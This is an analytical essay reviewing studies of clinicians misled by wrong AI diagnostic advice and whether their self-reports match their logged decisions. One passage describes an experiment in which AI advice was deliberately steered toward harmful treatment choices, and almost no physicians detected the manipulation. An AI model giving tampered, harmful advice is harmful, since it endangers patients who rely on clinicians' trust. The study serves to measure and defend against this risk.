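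They called participants "deferential" if they never got an image right when the AI had it wrong. The images were so hard that a doctor who ignored the AI could easily meet this definition. If she had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of 2.5 images, she would get none of them right about 74% of the time (0.885 to the power of 2.5). The definition therefore partly explains why deferential doctors had lower unaided scores.

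Two other experiments suggest that clinicians can be quite sceptical of AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, some of which had false AI marks. The very experienced readers rated those falsely marked scans as completely normal in 19 of 30 readings, both with and without the AI marks. For the inexperienced readers, the number fell from 19 without the marks to seven with them.

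The second experiment compared wrong advice from AI with wrong advice from human colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms after either an AI or another person had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. Clinicians may defer to AI less than to one another. The radiologists' scepticism also led them to dismiss a few cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

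### Expertise, task and order

More experienced clinicians did better in most of the experiments that compared experience levels. In the study by Pesapane and colleagues, when radiologists saw the AI's grade before recording their own, the least experienced adopted 41.7% of the AI's wrong grades and the most experienced adopted 30.0%. When they recorded their own grade first, the figures were 38.3% and 28.3%. These groups had only two radiologists each, and the groups in the aneurysm experiment had three, so one unusual person could change the result.

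The low unaided scores and the three-answer format are likelier than expertise to explain most of the large difference between the dermatology and Nottingham results. The screening readers in the Nottingham study were specialists with a median of 14 years' experience, and wrong advice still seems to have affected them strongly. The primary care doctors in the dermatology study averaged six years in practice and usually could not name the skin condition. Xu suggested in Zewe's article that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. That may be true, but these doctors' own diagnoses were usually wrong.

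The type of error also seems to matter. An expert can examine the spot marked by a false alarm and dismiss it, but when the AI misses something, the only protection is to search the whole image as if the software were not there. The Nottingham readers dismissed more false alarms with the AI than without it, but they found fewer of the cancers it missed. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study resisted false marks, but their results don't show how they would handle an aneurysm the AI had left unmarked. The wrong grades in the mammography experiments fall somewhere in between, since a grade can be too high or too low and the radiologist can check it against the image.

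The evidence is mixed on whether it helps doctors to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Pesapane and colleagues found that recording an answer first reduced the influence of wrong advice by only about two percentage points. Xu and colleagues found no difference in final accuracy between doctors who answered first and doctors who saw the AI first. However, showing the AI first raised the share of deferential doctors, by as much as 19 percentage points among those who read explanations from a language model. Because the researchers assigned the order at random, low skill is less likely to explain this result than other results based on the same definition of deference. But they divided 153 doctors among eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people.

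In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane still advises residents to form their own reading first. He calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer, but his own experiment suggests that the protection is weak.

### What hospital records leave out

Experiments like these exaggerate how often AI is wrong, and the participants know their answers won't affect a patient. Hospital records avoid both problems. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) analysed 117,063 CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large academic health system introduced detection software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and 62,915 of the scans were taken after its introduction.

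Radiologists agreed with the software in 84% of cases where it flagged a clot and 97% of cases where it found none. They rejected about 30% of its flags in the first year and about 12% by the second.

The 97% could easily arise without any trust in the software. Only about one scan in ten showed a clot, so radiologists who had never heard of the software would also agree with most of its negative results. The 84% is just as hard to interpret, as the example of three invented hospitals shows.

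| Of 100 scans that the software flags | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists diagnose a clot with the software | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| They would have diagnosed one without it | 84 | 70 | 70 |
| Extra diagnoses that are right | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Extra diagnoses that are wrong | 0 | 0 | 14 |

All three logs show 84% agreement, because a log contains only the first row. In hospital A, the software changed no diagnoses on these scans. In B it helped radiologists find 14 clots they would have missed, and in C it misled them into 14 false diagnoses. To tell A from the others, researchers need to know what the same radiologists would have decided about the same scans without the software, which is called the counterfactual. To tell B from C, they also need to know which patients had clots.

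The fall in rejected flags raises the same difficulty. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or may have begun checking it less carefully. Pressure from the hospital to avoid missed diagnoses could also have contributed. The developer also improved the interface during the period, and the sites started using the software at different times, so the early and late figures don't describe the same radiologists in the same conditions.

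In the records, 99.7% of the typical radiologist's alerts arrived after she had opened the scan. This doesn't show whether she had reached a decision before the alert arrived, because she may have been still searching the scan or already dictating her report. The records also show how often radiologists moved the pointer over the flagged image. Those who did so for about 26% of alerts agreed with the software most, at 91%. Agreement was about 81% both among those who did it least and among those who did it most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suspect that those who did it least tended to bypass the alerts and those who did it most tended to scrutinise them, which would mean that opposite habits can produce the same agreement rate.

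Later scans give only limited evidence of who was right when a radiologist rejected the software's flag. Among patients scanned again within 30 days, radiologist and software agreed in 65.4% of cases that there was no clot in the lungs, and in 30.8% that there was one. These percentages come from only about 26 patients, and doctors presumably had a reason to rescan them, so they may not be typical. A clot may also have formed after the first scan, or treatment may have dissolved one that was there.

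Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of the 54,150 scans from before the software's introduction and 10.3% of those from after, so the software did not cause a large net increase in diagnoses. But extra diagnoses on some scans could have offset missed ones on others. The patients also changed, with the share of scans from emergency departments rising from 56% to 75%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate the software's average effect. That estimate would not show whether the software changed the diagnosis on any particular scan.

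*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a baseline because it followed the same clinical auditors before and after they had AI. The auditors were ten licensed therapists at Headway, a company with a network of mental health providers. They checked notes from patients' first appointments against 13 pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether the note covered the patient's history of trauma. They audited 9,711 notes without AI. For the next 2,677, they could see a verdict and a short justification from the language model Claude Sonnet 4 before giving their own verdict.

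The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but individual changes ranged from a 35% fall to a 35% rise. Pass rates barely changed on criteria where auditors agreed with the AI less than 90% of the time, but changed considerably, in both directions, where they agreed more often. Auditors passed fewer treatment plans and more trauma histories than before.

This is roughly what would happen if the auditors had adopted the AI's standards, or if the AI had made them more accurate. In the first case, the AI might be stricter than the auditors on some criteria and more lenient on others. In the second, the AI could help by quoting details of past trauma, which can be scattered through a note and hard to find. McLeod and colleagues raise both possibilities but cannot choose between them, because nobody independently established which notes should have passed. The auditors also saw different notes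 in the two periods, and the later ones may have been better or worse.

Running the same model on the older notes would show how often the auditors agreed with the AI before they could see its verdicts. If agreement rose from, say, 85% to 97% once they could see them, that would be good evidence that the AI influenced the auditors, but not that it caused errors. A hospital could go further and hide the AI's output on a random sample of scans until the radiologist had signed a preliminary report. Comparing these reports with those on the other scans would measure the software's effect, and any changes radiologists made after seeing the output would show which individual decisions it had altered.

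### The mammography result and the teleradiology survey

On the cancers that the AI missed, the Nottingham readers' median sensitivity dropped by 32 percentage points. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 6.2% of teleradiologists agreed that they look less thoroughly when the AI labels a scan negative. Subtracting one figure from the other would not show how many radiologists AI misleads without their knowing or admitting it, because the first is a drop in the share of cancers detected and the second is a share of radiologists.

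Combining the 32 points and the 6.2% into one number would be meaningless, because the first measures a change in how many cancers the median reader found and the second is a share of people. If every reader's sensitivity had fallen by exactly 32 points, the AI would have affected 100% of the readers, and the p-value suggests that the real proportion was close to that. Subtracting 6.2% from 100% would not give a meaningful figure either, because the two groups had little in common. The Nottingham readers were British breast specialists who had hardly used AI, and their test set included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The teleradiologists answered about software they used at work, and the survey recorded none of their decisions, so they may have been just as susceptible as the Nottingham readers or hardly susceptible.

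The survey item was also about thoroughness, which barely changed in Nottingham. A reader there could have said she searched just as carefully with the AI and been wrong by only about one fixation in half a minute. Yet she might have found only half as many of the cancers that the AI missed as she would have without it. To learn whether radiologists underestimate the AI's effect on them, researchers would have to ask each reader how often it had misled her and compare her answer with her results on the same cases. A few studies have tried to do this.

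## Studies that recorded both testimony and decisions

A short search, mostly of PubMed, found no study that logged clinicians' AI-assisted diagnoses, interviewed them afterwards and found that they denied errors recorded in the log, though the search may have missed one. For now, the belief that clinicians deny being misled, even though their decisions show it, comes from comparing surveys of some clinicians with experiments on others, as with the teleradiologists and the Nottingham readers.

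Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) came close to running such a study in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. They had radiologists decide whether 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan, once without AI and three times with results presented as coming from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the results wrong. On the four cancers that the supposed AI called normal, the five radiologists in the analysis missed an estimated 2.7% without AI and 20.7 to 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the result. The researchers explained the deception at the end and could then have asked each radiologist how often the false results had misled them, but the paper reports no answers to that question. They left a sixth radiologist out of the analysis, who had doubted the cover story and guessed that the experimenter was interested in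 the radiologist's own behaviour.

Other researchers did ask participants about the AI's part in their decisions, though hardly ever about being misled.

### Interviews after logged diagnoses

The closest match is a study from a hospital in Khon Kaen, Thailand. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, had five general practitioners and six radiologists diagnose 150 ultrasound images of the gallbladder and bile ducts. Each doctor read the images twice, four weeks apart, once alone and once with software called BiTNet. The software labels an image as normal or as one of 14 abnormalities, and displays a confidence score, a heatmap and its three most likely answers. Five doctors started without the software and six started with it, so practice on the first round cannot easily explain the results, though it might in the Nottingham study.

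Overall, the doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis were about 3.3 times as high with BiTNet as without it. But when its top suggestion was wrong, their odds of giving that same wrong answer were 3.9 times as high as when they read the images alone (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 6.2). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a doctor working alone gave the software's wrong answer on 10% of these images (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 3.9 would raise that to about 30%. Because the same doctors read the same images with and without the software, this comparison is good evidence that the software misled some of them.

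A senior researcher then interviewed every doctor. Seven said they looked at the image again when the software disagreed with them, and four said they mostly trusted their own judgement.

The four doctors come closest to denying that the software misled them, and the log could have been used to check this. If they were right, they should have given the software's wrong answers about as often with it as without it, and the other seven should account for most of the increase. Readers can't check this because the paper gives only one odds ratio for all 11 doctors and totals for the interview answers. The seven who looked again didn't claim anything about what they decided afterwards. Looking again is careful practice, but a doctor may still replace a right answer with a wrong one after doing it.

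The interview topics didn't include mistakes. The research team also included people who had developed BiTNet, which may have made the doctors more polite about it. Some of the doctors' answers are also hard to verify. Most reported that they considered the software's suggestion only after making their own decision, but it was on the screen from the start and nobody recorded an earlier answer. According to the paper's text, the doctors used the software on almost all images, but according to its table of interview answers, nine of the 11 used it only on certain ones. Wiratchawa and colleagues suggest that future studies use eye tracking and interaction logs, which would help establish when doctors consider the suggestion and how often they use it.

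Wiratchawa and colleagues compare the interviews with the statistics on one point, concluding that the confidence score affected decisions most, whereas the doctors gave priority to the heatmap. This is a weak example of a mismatch. Only five doctors said they looked at the heatmap first, against four who said the confidence score. The statistical ranking is also doubtful because it relies on p-values, which depend on how precisely an effect is measured as well as on its size. The odds ratio is higher for the heatmap, at 13.0 when it covered the right area, than for a high confidence score, at 2.9. However, the confidence interval printed for the 13.0 runs from 2.9 to 3.8, so at least one of these numbers is a misprint. The analysis also used only the readings with the software. The software is probably right more often when the heatmap covers the right area, and a competent doctor will agree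 with a right answer whether or not the heatmap had any influence.

The interviews helped to explain why the doctors' average accuracy rose from 68% in the first session to 72% in the second, even though six of the 11 had the software in the first session and only five in the second. The doctors said they had forgotten their individual answers but remembered that most of the images were normal, as 107 of the 150 were.

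Intensive-care researchers have also combined testimony and decisions by asking clinicians to think aloud. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 clinicians worked through cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with treatment recommendations from an AI. The researchers examined both what the clinicians prescribed and how they thought the AI influenced them. Some clinicians ignored the AI in every decision, while others "negotiated" with it, relying on its recommendations only in part. A clinician who accepts only part of a recommendation can truthfully say either that she used it or that she didn't follow it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), doctors similarly think aloud through four sepsis cases, rate the AI's usefulness in each case where they saw it, and then reflect on their decisions in an interview. But sepsis has few evidence-based treatment protocols,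 so there is often no agreed right answer against which to count errors.

### Asking whether the AI changed an answer

Clinicians' claims about whether they changed their minds are easier to check. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students about this in an online survey. Each participant received three randomly chosen examinations from a set of 21, all X-rays of the arm or hand. Forty of the 94 participants viewed them on a phone. They judged each image first without the AI and then with its heatmap. After seeing the whole examination, they received the AI's verdict on whether it showed anything abnormal and answered once more. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations.

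In the survey, participants reported whether the AI had changed their mind, first after the heatmap and again after the verdict. They could answer "yes", "no", or "no, but it did make me reconsider my initial decision". The first two rows below show shares of the answers given after the verdict. The other two compare accuracy before any AI feedback with accuracy after all of it.

| | Qualified radiographers | Students |
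|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it changed my mind" | 19.3% | 32.7% |
| "No, but it made me reconsider" | 12.9% | 27.0% |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −4.3 points | −9.6 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +14.7 points | +13.0 points |

Many participants admitted to changing their decisions. If answers that mention reconsidering are included, the radiographers acknowledged some effect from the AI in about 32% of their answers, and the students in about 60%. Few of the teleradiologists admitted to looking less thoroughly, but the radiographers and students were asked about a decision they had just made, and they could answer "yes" without admitting a mistake, because sometimes the AI had corrected them.

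The 19.3% and the 4.3 points measure different things. The "yes" answers cover every examination, including those where the AI was right, while the 4.3 points are the net loss of accuracy on only the examinations where the AI was wrong. If 15 answers in 100 went from right to wrong and 11 went from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only four points even though 26 answers had changed.

The loss is also uncertain. Only 39 of the radiographers' decisions came after a wrong verdict, so 4.3 points amount to fewer than two decisions. The students made 53 such decisions, so 9.6 points amount to about five. Participants also gave their unaided answers one image at a time, but their final answer after seeing every image in the examination. A fracture that is invisible from one angle can be obvious from another, so the extra views probably raised accuracy and hid some of the harm from the wrong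 verdicts. Rainey and colleagues also asked for a diagnosis after participants had seen all the images but before the verdict appeared. Those answers would have been a better baseline, but the researchers left them out of the analysis.

Students reported more changes than radiographers and also lost more accuracy, so testimony and behaviour agree at the group level. But with only two groups, there would be a 50% chance of this agreement even if the reports were unrelated to behaviour.

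The survey could support a much better test, because it recorded each participant's diagnosis before and after the verdict for each examination, and whether they claimed to have changed their mind. Answering "no" after changing a diagnosis would be a simple kind of false denial, since it concerns what the person did rather than why. Rainey and colleagues recognised that the switching was self-reported and checked it against the diagnoses, but only for radiographers and students as groups. If 20 of 100 diagnoses changed and participants said "yes" 20 times, the group figures would match even if every "yes" referred to a diagnosis that had not changed.

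An earlier study by the same team looks more like blanket denial. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 reporting radiographers, who have postgraduate training in writing diagnoses from X-rays. Each viewed 18 examinations with an AI's heatmaps and verdict, and said whether the AI would cause them to change their initial diagnosis. Of the 216 responses, two were "yes", 35 were "maybe" and 179 were "no". (The percentages in the paper don't agree with one another, so the counts are safer.)

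However, these radiographers already agreed with the AI in most cases. Their majority diagnosis matched the AI's on 26 of the 30 examinations, and they reported full agreement in 147 of the 216 responses, partial agreement in 46 and none in 23. Someone who already agrees with the AI can truthfully say that it wouldn't change her mind. If all 37 "yes" and "maybe" responses came from the 69 without full agreement, the radiographers considered switching in about half of those cases, but the paper doesn't provide that breakdown.

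Rainey and colleagues also had no independent diagnoses for these images, so they treated the majority view of the 12 radiographers as correct. If most of them had accepted an AI error, it would have counted as the right answer. The survey question was hypothetical as well.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* has a better format. Emergency doctors checked chest X-rays for a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung. They recorded a first answer, saw the AI's result, and then had to state whether it had changed their decision. After the AI's alert, they ordered a CT scan for about two thirds of the subtle cases they had first missed. But the researchers used only cases where the AI was correct, so doctors who said it had changed their decision were reporting that it had helped. Repeating the study with some deliberately incorrect AI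 results would come close to the missing study.

### Doctors who said that AI influenced them

In one experiment with many wrong AI suggestions, nearly all the doctors acknowledged that the AI had some influence on them. Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, had 45 ophthalmologists in Japan grade 120 photographs of the back of the eye as showing no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma. At least a week later, the doctors graded the same photographs with an AI's grade on the screen, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong by one step in 30% of cases. The researchers then asked the doctors how much the AI had influenced their second judgement.

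The paper's percentages fit 44 people, of whom one answered "none", ten "little", 24 "mild" and nine "strong", so 33 reported at least a mild influence from the AI. According to the text, trainees reported more influence than experts, though the difference was not statistically significant. The table shows the opposite, but its labels are almost certainly swapped for this question, because the percentages in the "expert" row work out to whole people in a group of 18, and the other questions show that there were 18 trainees. If so, 15 of 18 trainees and 18 of 26 experts chose "mild" or "strong".

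The trainees' accuracy also varied more depending on whether the AI was right. They graded 66.5% of photographs correctly when it was right and 41.5% when it was wrong, compared with 62.3% and 52.7% for the experts. As in the survey of radiographers and students, the less experienced group both reported and showed more influence from the AI.

This result counts against the idea that clinicians generally deny being influenced by AI. It is weaker evidence on whether they deny being misled. Accuracy over all the photographs rose from 48.4% to 59.6% with the AI, and on the photographs where the AI was wrong, accuracy did not fall significantly below the first reading. An ophthalmologist who answered "mild" may have been thinking of the times the AI helped. Kashiwagi and colleagues didn't ask about the harmful cases separately or compare each doctor's answer with that doctor's grades.

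In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents reviewed their earlier mammogram grades alongside the AI's assessment and gave a reason for every change. They changed 216 of 2,230 grades. Because they could see their earlier grades, these were deliberate revisions, not ordinary variation between readings. The residents attributed 79 changes to a finding that they had overlooked and the AI had highlighted, 70 to trusting the AI over their first judgement, and 67 to other or unclear reasons.

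Of the changes, 131 moved the grade closer to the one two experts had agreed on, 80 moved it further away and five did neither. The paper doesn't report which reasons the residents gave for the 80. They may have attributed as many as 70 of them to trust in the AI, or none. If they mostly said they had overlooked a finding, they were citing the image to explain changes that took them further from the experts' grades. If they mostly cited trust, they knew they had deferred to the AI, and a hospital could ask its staff to flag such changes for a second look. The researchers already have the data for this comparison. They also list the AI's perceived "misleading value" among the study's outcomes but give no result for it.

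Residents had to explain themselves only when they changed a grade or their confidence in it, so the study didn't ask about cases where a resident kept a wrong grade with the same confidence because the AI seemed to agree. In 325 cases, residents changed their confidence but not their grade, and in 271 of these they cited trust in the AI. Some of the added confidence may have been in wrong grades, but the paper doesn't separate those cases from the ones where the grade was right.

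### Ratings of usefulness and trust

A team at Imperial College London has criticised self-report more directly, based on two prescribing experiments. In the larger one, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors used a computer to prescribe for 16 sepsis patients each. They chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case notes. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation of which patient data had most influenced them.

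Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the case notes for the same patients. The difference was 85 ml for doctors who also saw the explanation and 70 ml for doctors who saw colleagues' doses. Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Their size is hard to interpret because differences in either direction count as positive, so ordinary disagreement between doctors adds to them.

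At the end, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor's doses matched the AI's when its advice included an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on self-report as a way to evaluate explanations.

Yet on average the doctors' opinion of the explanations was about right. They rated them low (2.2 from doctors in training and 2.0 from consultants), and the explanations made no appreciable difference to what they prescribed. The mismatch between ratings and behaviour was at the level of individual doctors, where the comparison is poor because the rating concerned the explanation, while the log measured how closely the doctor followed the recommendation. A doctor can accept the dose and find the explanation useless without contradicting herself. The same is true of a doctor who would have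 chosen that dose anyway, but the experiment couldn't identify such doctors because it didn't record a dose before they saw the advice.

A fairer test would be whether doctors who rated the explanations highly moved closer to the AI with an explanation than without one. But if the 16 patients were spread evenly over the four conditions, each doctor had only about four in each, too few to measure one person's response to an explanation with any precision.

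The doctors were also lukewarm about using such a system for sepsis (2.55 out of 5 from those in training and 2.16 from consultants), even though its advice had shifted their doses. This is closer to a mismatch between what they said and what they did, though a doctor can be influenced by advice she would rather not receive.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports the second experiment, in which 19 intensive-care doctors treated a mannequin in a simulated ward, with an experimenter as the nurse. Each doctor chose doses, saw an AI recommendation that was either safe or unsafe, and could then revise them. This log is much better than the first experiment's because it has the doses from before and after the advice, which give a weight of advice for each decision. The doctors also wore glasses that tracked their gaze. They looked at the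 AI's screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe, but nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it.

Afterwards the doctors rated how useful each of the four explanations was. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between these ratings and gaze for any of them. The lowest-rated explanation, examples from the AI's training data, averaged 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet the doctors looked at it 6.1 times as much as its size on the screen would predict, more than at any of the other three. The doctors misjudged themselves if people look longest at what they find useful, but people also look for a long time at things they can't make sense of, and a clear explanation may need only a glance.

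The lack of correlation is weak evidence in a group this small. With 19 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a true absence of effect from a shortage of participants. The earlier study had 86 people, which lowers the threshold to about 0.21. Its result is therefore stronger evidence, although it could still have missed a weak correlation.

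Neither experiment included a question about being misled. A doctor's rating of an explanation as useful or useless doesn't show whether she thought that the AI had influenced her or that she had made an error. The doctors also gave their ratings after the whole session, so each rating covered several patients.

Case-by-case ratings can track behaviour much better. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, had cancer doctors choose a radiotherapy dose for the rest of a patient's treatment, see an AI's recommendation and choose again. The doctors rated their trust in each recommendation from 0 to 5. They changed 41 of 72 decisions for lung cancer and 34 of 72 for liver cancer. The more they trusted a recommendation, the closer their final dose was to it, with a correlation of 0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70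 for liver cancer.

This doesn't prove that the doctors knew how much the AI had influenced them. A doctor whose first dose was already close to the AI's will probably trust the recommendation and end up close to it without changing the dose. Niraula and colleagues recorded the first doses, so they could have compared trust with how far each doctor's dose moved, but the correlations they report use only the final dose. The study does show that a rating of trust in one recommendation can correspond to one decision, even though an overall rating of explanations did not correspond to prescribing over a whole session.

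Clinicians' confidence can be a poor guide to whether AI has misled them. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, when an AI gave 50 general practitioners wrong advice about skin lesions, their correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and their confidence rose by 5.7.

### What they were asked and what the logs recorded

Outside medicine, some researchers treat awareness of AI's influence as a separate quantity to measure. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* defines it as how accurately students recognise the AI's influence on their own decisions. None of the clinical studies in the table below reports this accuracy for individual clinicians or publishes clinicians' answers to a direct question about being misled.

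| Study | Question to the clinicians | What the researchers logged | Did they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiratchawa and colleagues | What do you do when the AI disagrees with you? | Diagnoses with and without AI, including cases where it was wrong | Unknown, because the paper doesn't link the answers to each doctor's log |
| Rainey and colleagues, 2025 | Did the AI change your mind? | Diagnoses before and after the AI's feedback | Yes in direction for the two groups; unknown for individuals |
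| Rainey and colleagues, 2024 | Would the AI change your mind? | Initial diagnoses and agreement with the AI | Unknown, with few disagreements and no independent right answers |
| *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* | Did the AI change your decision? | Decisions before and after the AI's result | No test of errors, because the AI was always right |
| Kashiwagi and colleagues | How much did the AI influence you? | Grades with and without AI, which was wrong in 30% of cases | Yes in direction for the two groups; unknown for individuals |
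| *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* | Why did you change this grade? | Each change, and whether it moved towards the experts' grade | Unknown, because the paper doesn't separate the reasons for harmful changes |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | How useful were the explanations? | Doses with and without AI, but no first dose from the same doctor | Yes on average; no correlation across individuals |
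| Nagendran and colleagues, 2024 | How useful was each explanation? | Gaze, and doses before and after the advice | No correlation with gaze, in 19 doctors |
| Niraula and colleagues | How far do you trust this recommendation? | Doses before and after the advice | Yes for closeness to the AI's dose; unknown for movement towards it |

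## Whether clinicians notice that the AI is wrong

Clinicians can't report AI errors they never noticed, and when they notice one in time, they usually reject the advice and so aren't misled. Most truthful reports of being misled must therefore come from clinicians who found out afterwards. Even frank clinicians will rarely report being misled if they rarely find out about it.

Researchers rarely ask participants directly whether they noticed an error. They more often ask how reliable the AI seemed, how confident participants felt, or whether participants would have stopped the AI from acting on its own.

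### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 223 physicians online, each of whom took part in one of two experiments. The physicians imagined treating a fictitious rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Physicians rarely learn the outcome of every decision this quickly at work.

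The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

The table shows what the average physician would have seen. The recoveries are calculated from how often physicians gave the drug and the recovery rates the researchers set.

| Average per physician | Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1, "less sensitive" | Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "less sensitive" |
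|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug, of 30 | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Of these, recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Patients not given the drug | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Of these, recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All recoveries, of 30 | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Physicians' rating of the drug (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

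The correct rating is the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

In the first experiment, the physicians followed the AI's labels and gave more of the "highly sensitive" group a drug that worked. As a result, about five more patients recovered in that group, which made the AI look right. To notice the error, a physician had to ignore the total recoveries and compare only the patients who got the drug, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

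Even that comparison would not have settled the matter for an individual physician. If the software decided each recovery at random, the two rates would differ by more than 14 percentage points about a third of the time. Even with perfect notes, a physician could not have ruled out a real difference of 18.5 points, the gap between the two average ratings. Physicians also had some reason to believe the labels. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, and Vinas and colleagues think they probably assumed it had. The first experiment is therefore good evidence that the labels influenced physicians, but weaker evidence that the physicians ignored something obvious.

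After the last patient, the physicians in this experiment rated the AI's classification from 1 (very unreliable) to 5 (very reliable). The labels carried no information, but the average rating was 3.65, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Some physicians must have rated the AI unreliable, because ratings of 3, 4 and 5 alone cannot produce the reported standard deviation of 1.05. Yet the ratings had no detectable relation to how closely a physician's treatment choices followed the labels. Timing may partly explain this. A physician who realized at patient 50 that the labels carried no information would have rated the AI unreliable after following it for most of the session, and the analysis averages her choices over all 60 patients.

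What physicians missed in the second experiment was much easier to see. The average physician withheld the drug from about 25 patients, and about 18 of them got better anyway. When 70% recover untreated, no drug can raise the recovery rate by more than 30 points, but the physicians rated this one at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. (Some may have read the scale differently, for instance as the share of treated patients who recovered. That would explain the 67.6 but not the 47.2, since the true share was 70% in both groups.)

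The AI probably did not cause most of this. People often credit a useless treatment when many patients recover on their own, and Vinas and colleagues chose a high recovery rate for that reason. Only the 20-point gap between the two groups can be attributed to the labels. The researchers dropped the reliability question from the second experiment, so nobody knows how many of those 118 physicians had come to doubt the AI.

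These physicians had only a label and an outcome to go by, without the patient histories, test results and colleagues that doctors have in practice. But with so little else to look at, the outcomes should have been hard to miss.

### Advice steered towards harm

In a 2026 experiment that Hudes describes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, only two of 225 physicians detected that the AI advice they were given had been manipulated. The physicians worked through written cases in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for patients with serious brain conditions. When the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful option, physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound.

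Many of the other 223 may have thought a recommendation was poor and chosen something else without suspecting that anyone had tampered with it. Physicians avoided the harmful option in about half of the targeted decisions, and two people cannot account for all of those. Doctors expect software to make mistakes, and sabotage is a much more unusual explanation for a bad suggestion.

The number of detections therefore depends heavily on how the researchers asked. A general question at the end, such as whether anything had seemed unusual, would probably produce few. Asking after each case whether the advice was sound would produce more, partly because the question would make physicians check. Without knowing the wording, we can infer little from the two detections about how many physicians recognised a harmful recommendation as harmful. The harmful choices are firmer evidence, although part of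 the gap between 49.4% and 2.0% may reflect the benefit of sound advice, as in the trial of chatbot-assisted doctors in Pakistan.

Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* describes a smaller study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. One message concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the AI drafted a generic answer about stomach viruses. Five of the 20 physicians flagged the omission. To notice it, they had to assess the parent's message independently of the draft, because sentences about stomach viruses can be accurate and a physician who checked the draft line by line might have found nothing to correct.

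### Confidence when the advice is wrong

Clinicians who sense that advice is wrong might feel less sure of the decisions they make with it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded participants' confidence after every decision. The 21 participants ranged from medical students to practising clinicians. Each read the notes of four children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation, with software support for two of them. The software underlined sentences that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis.

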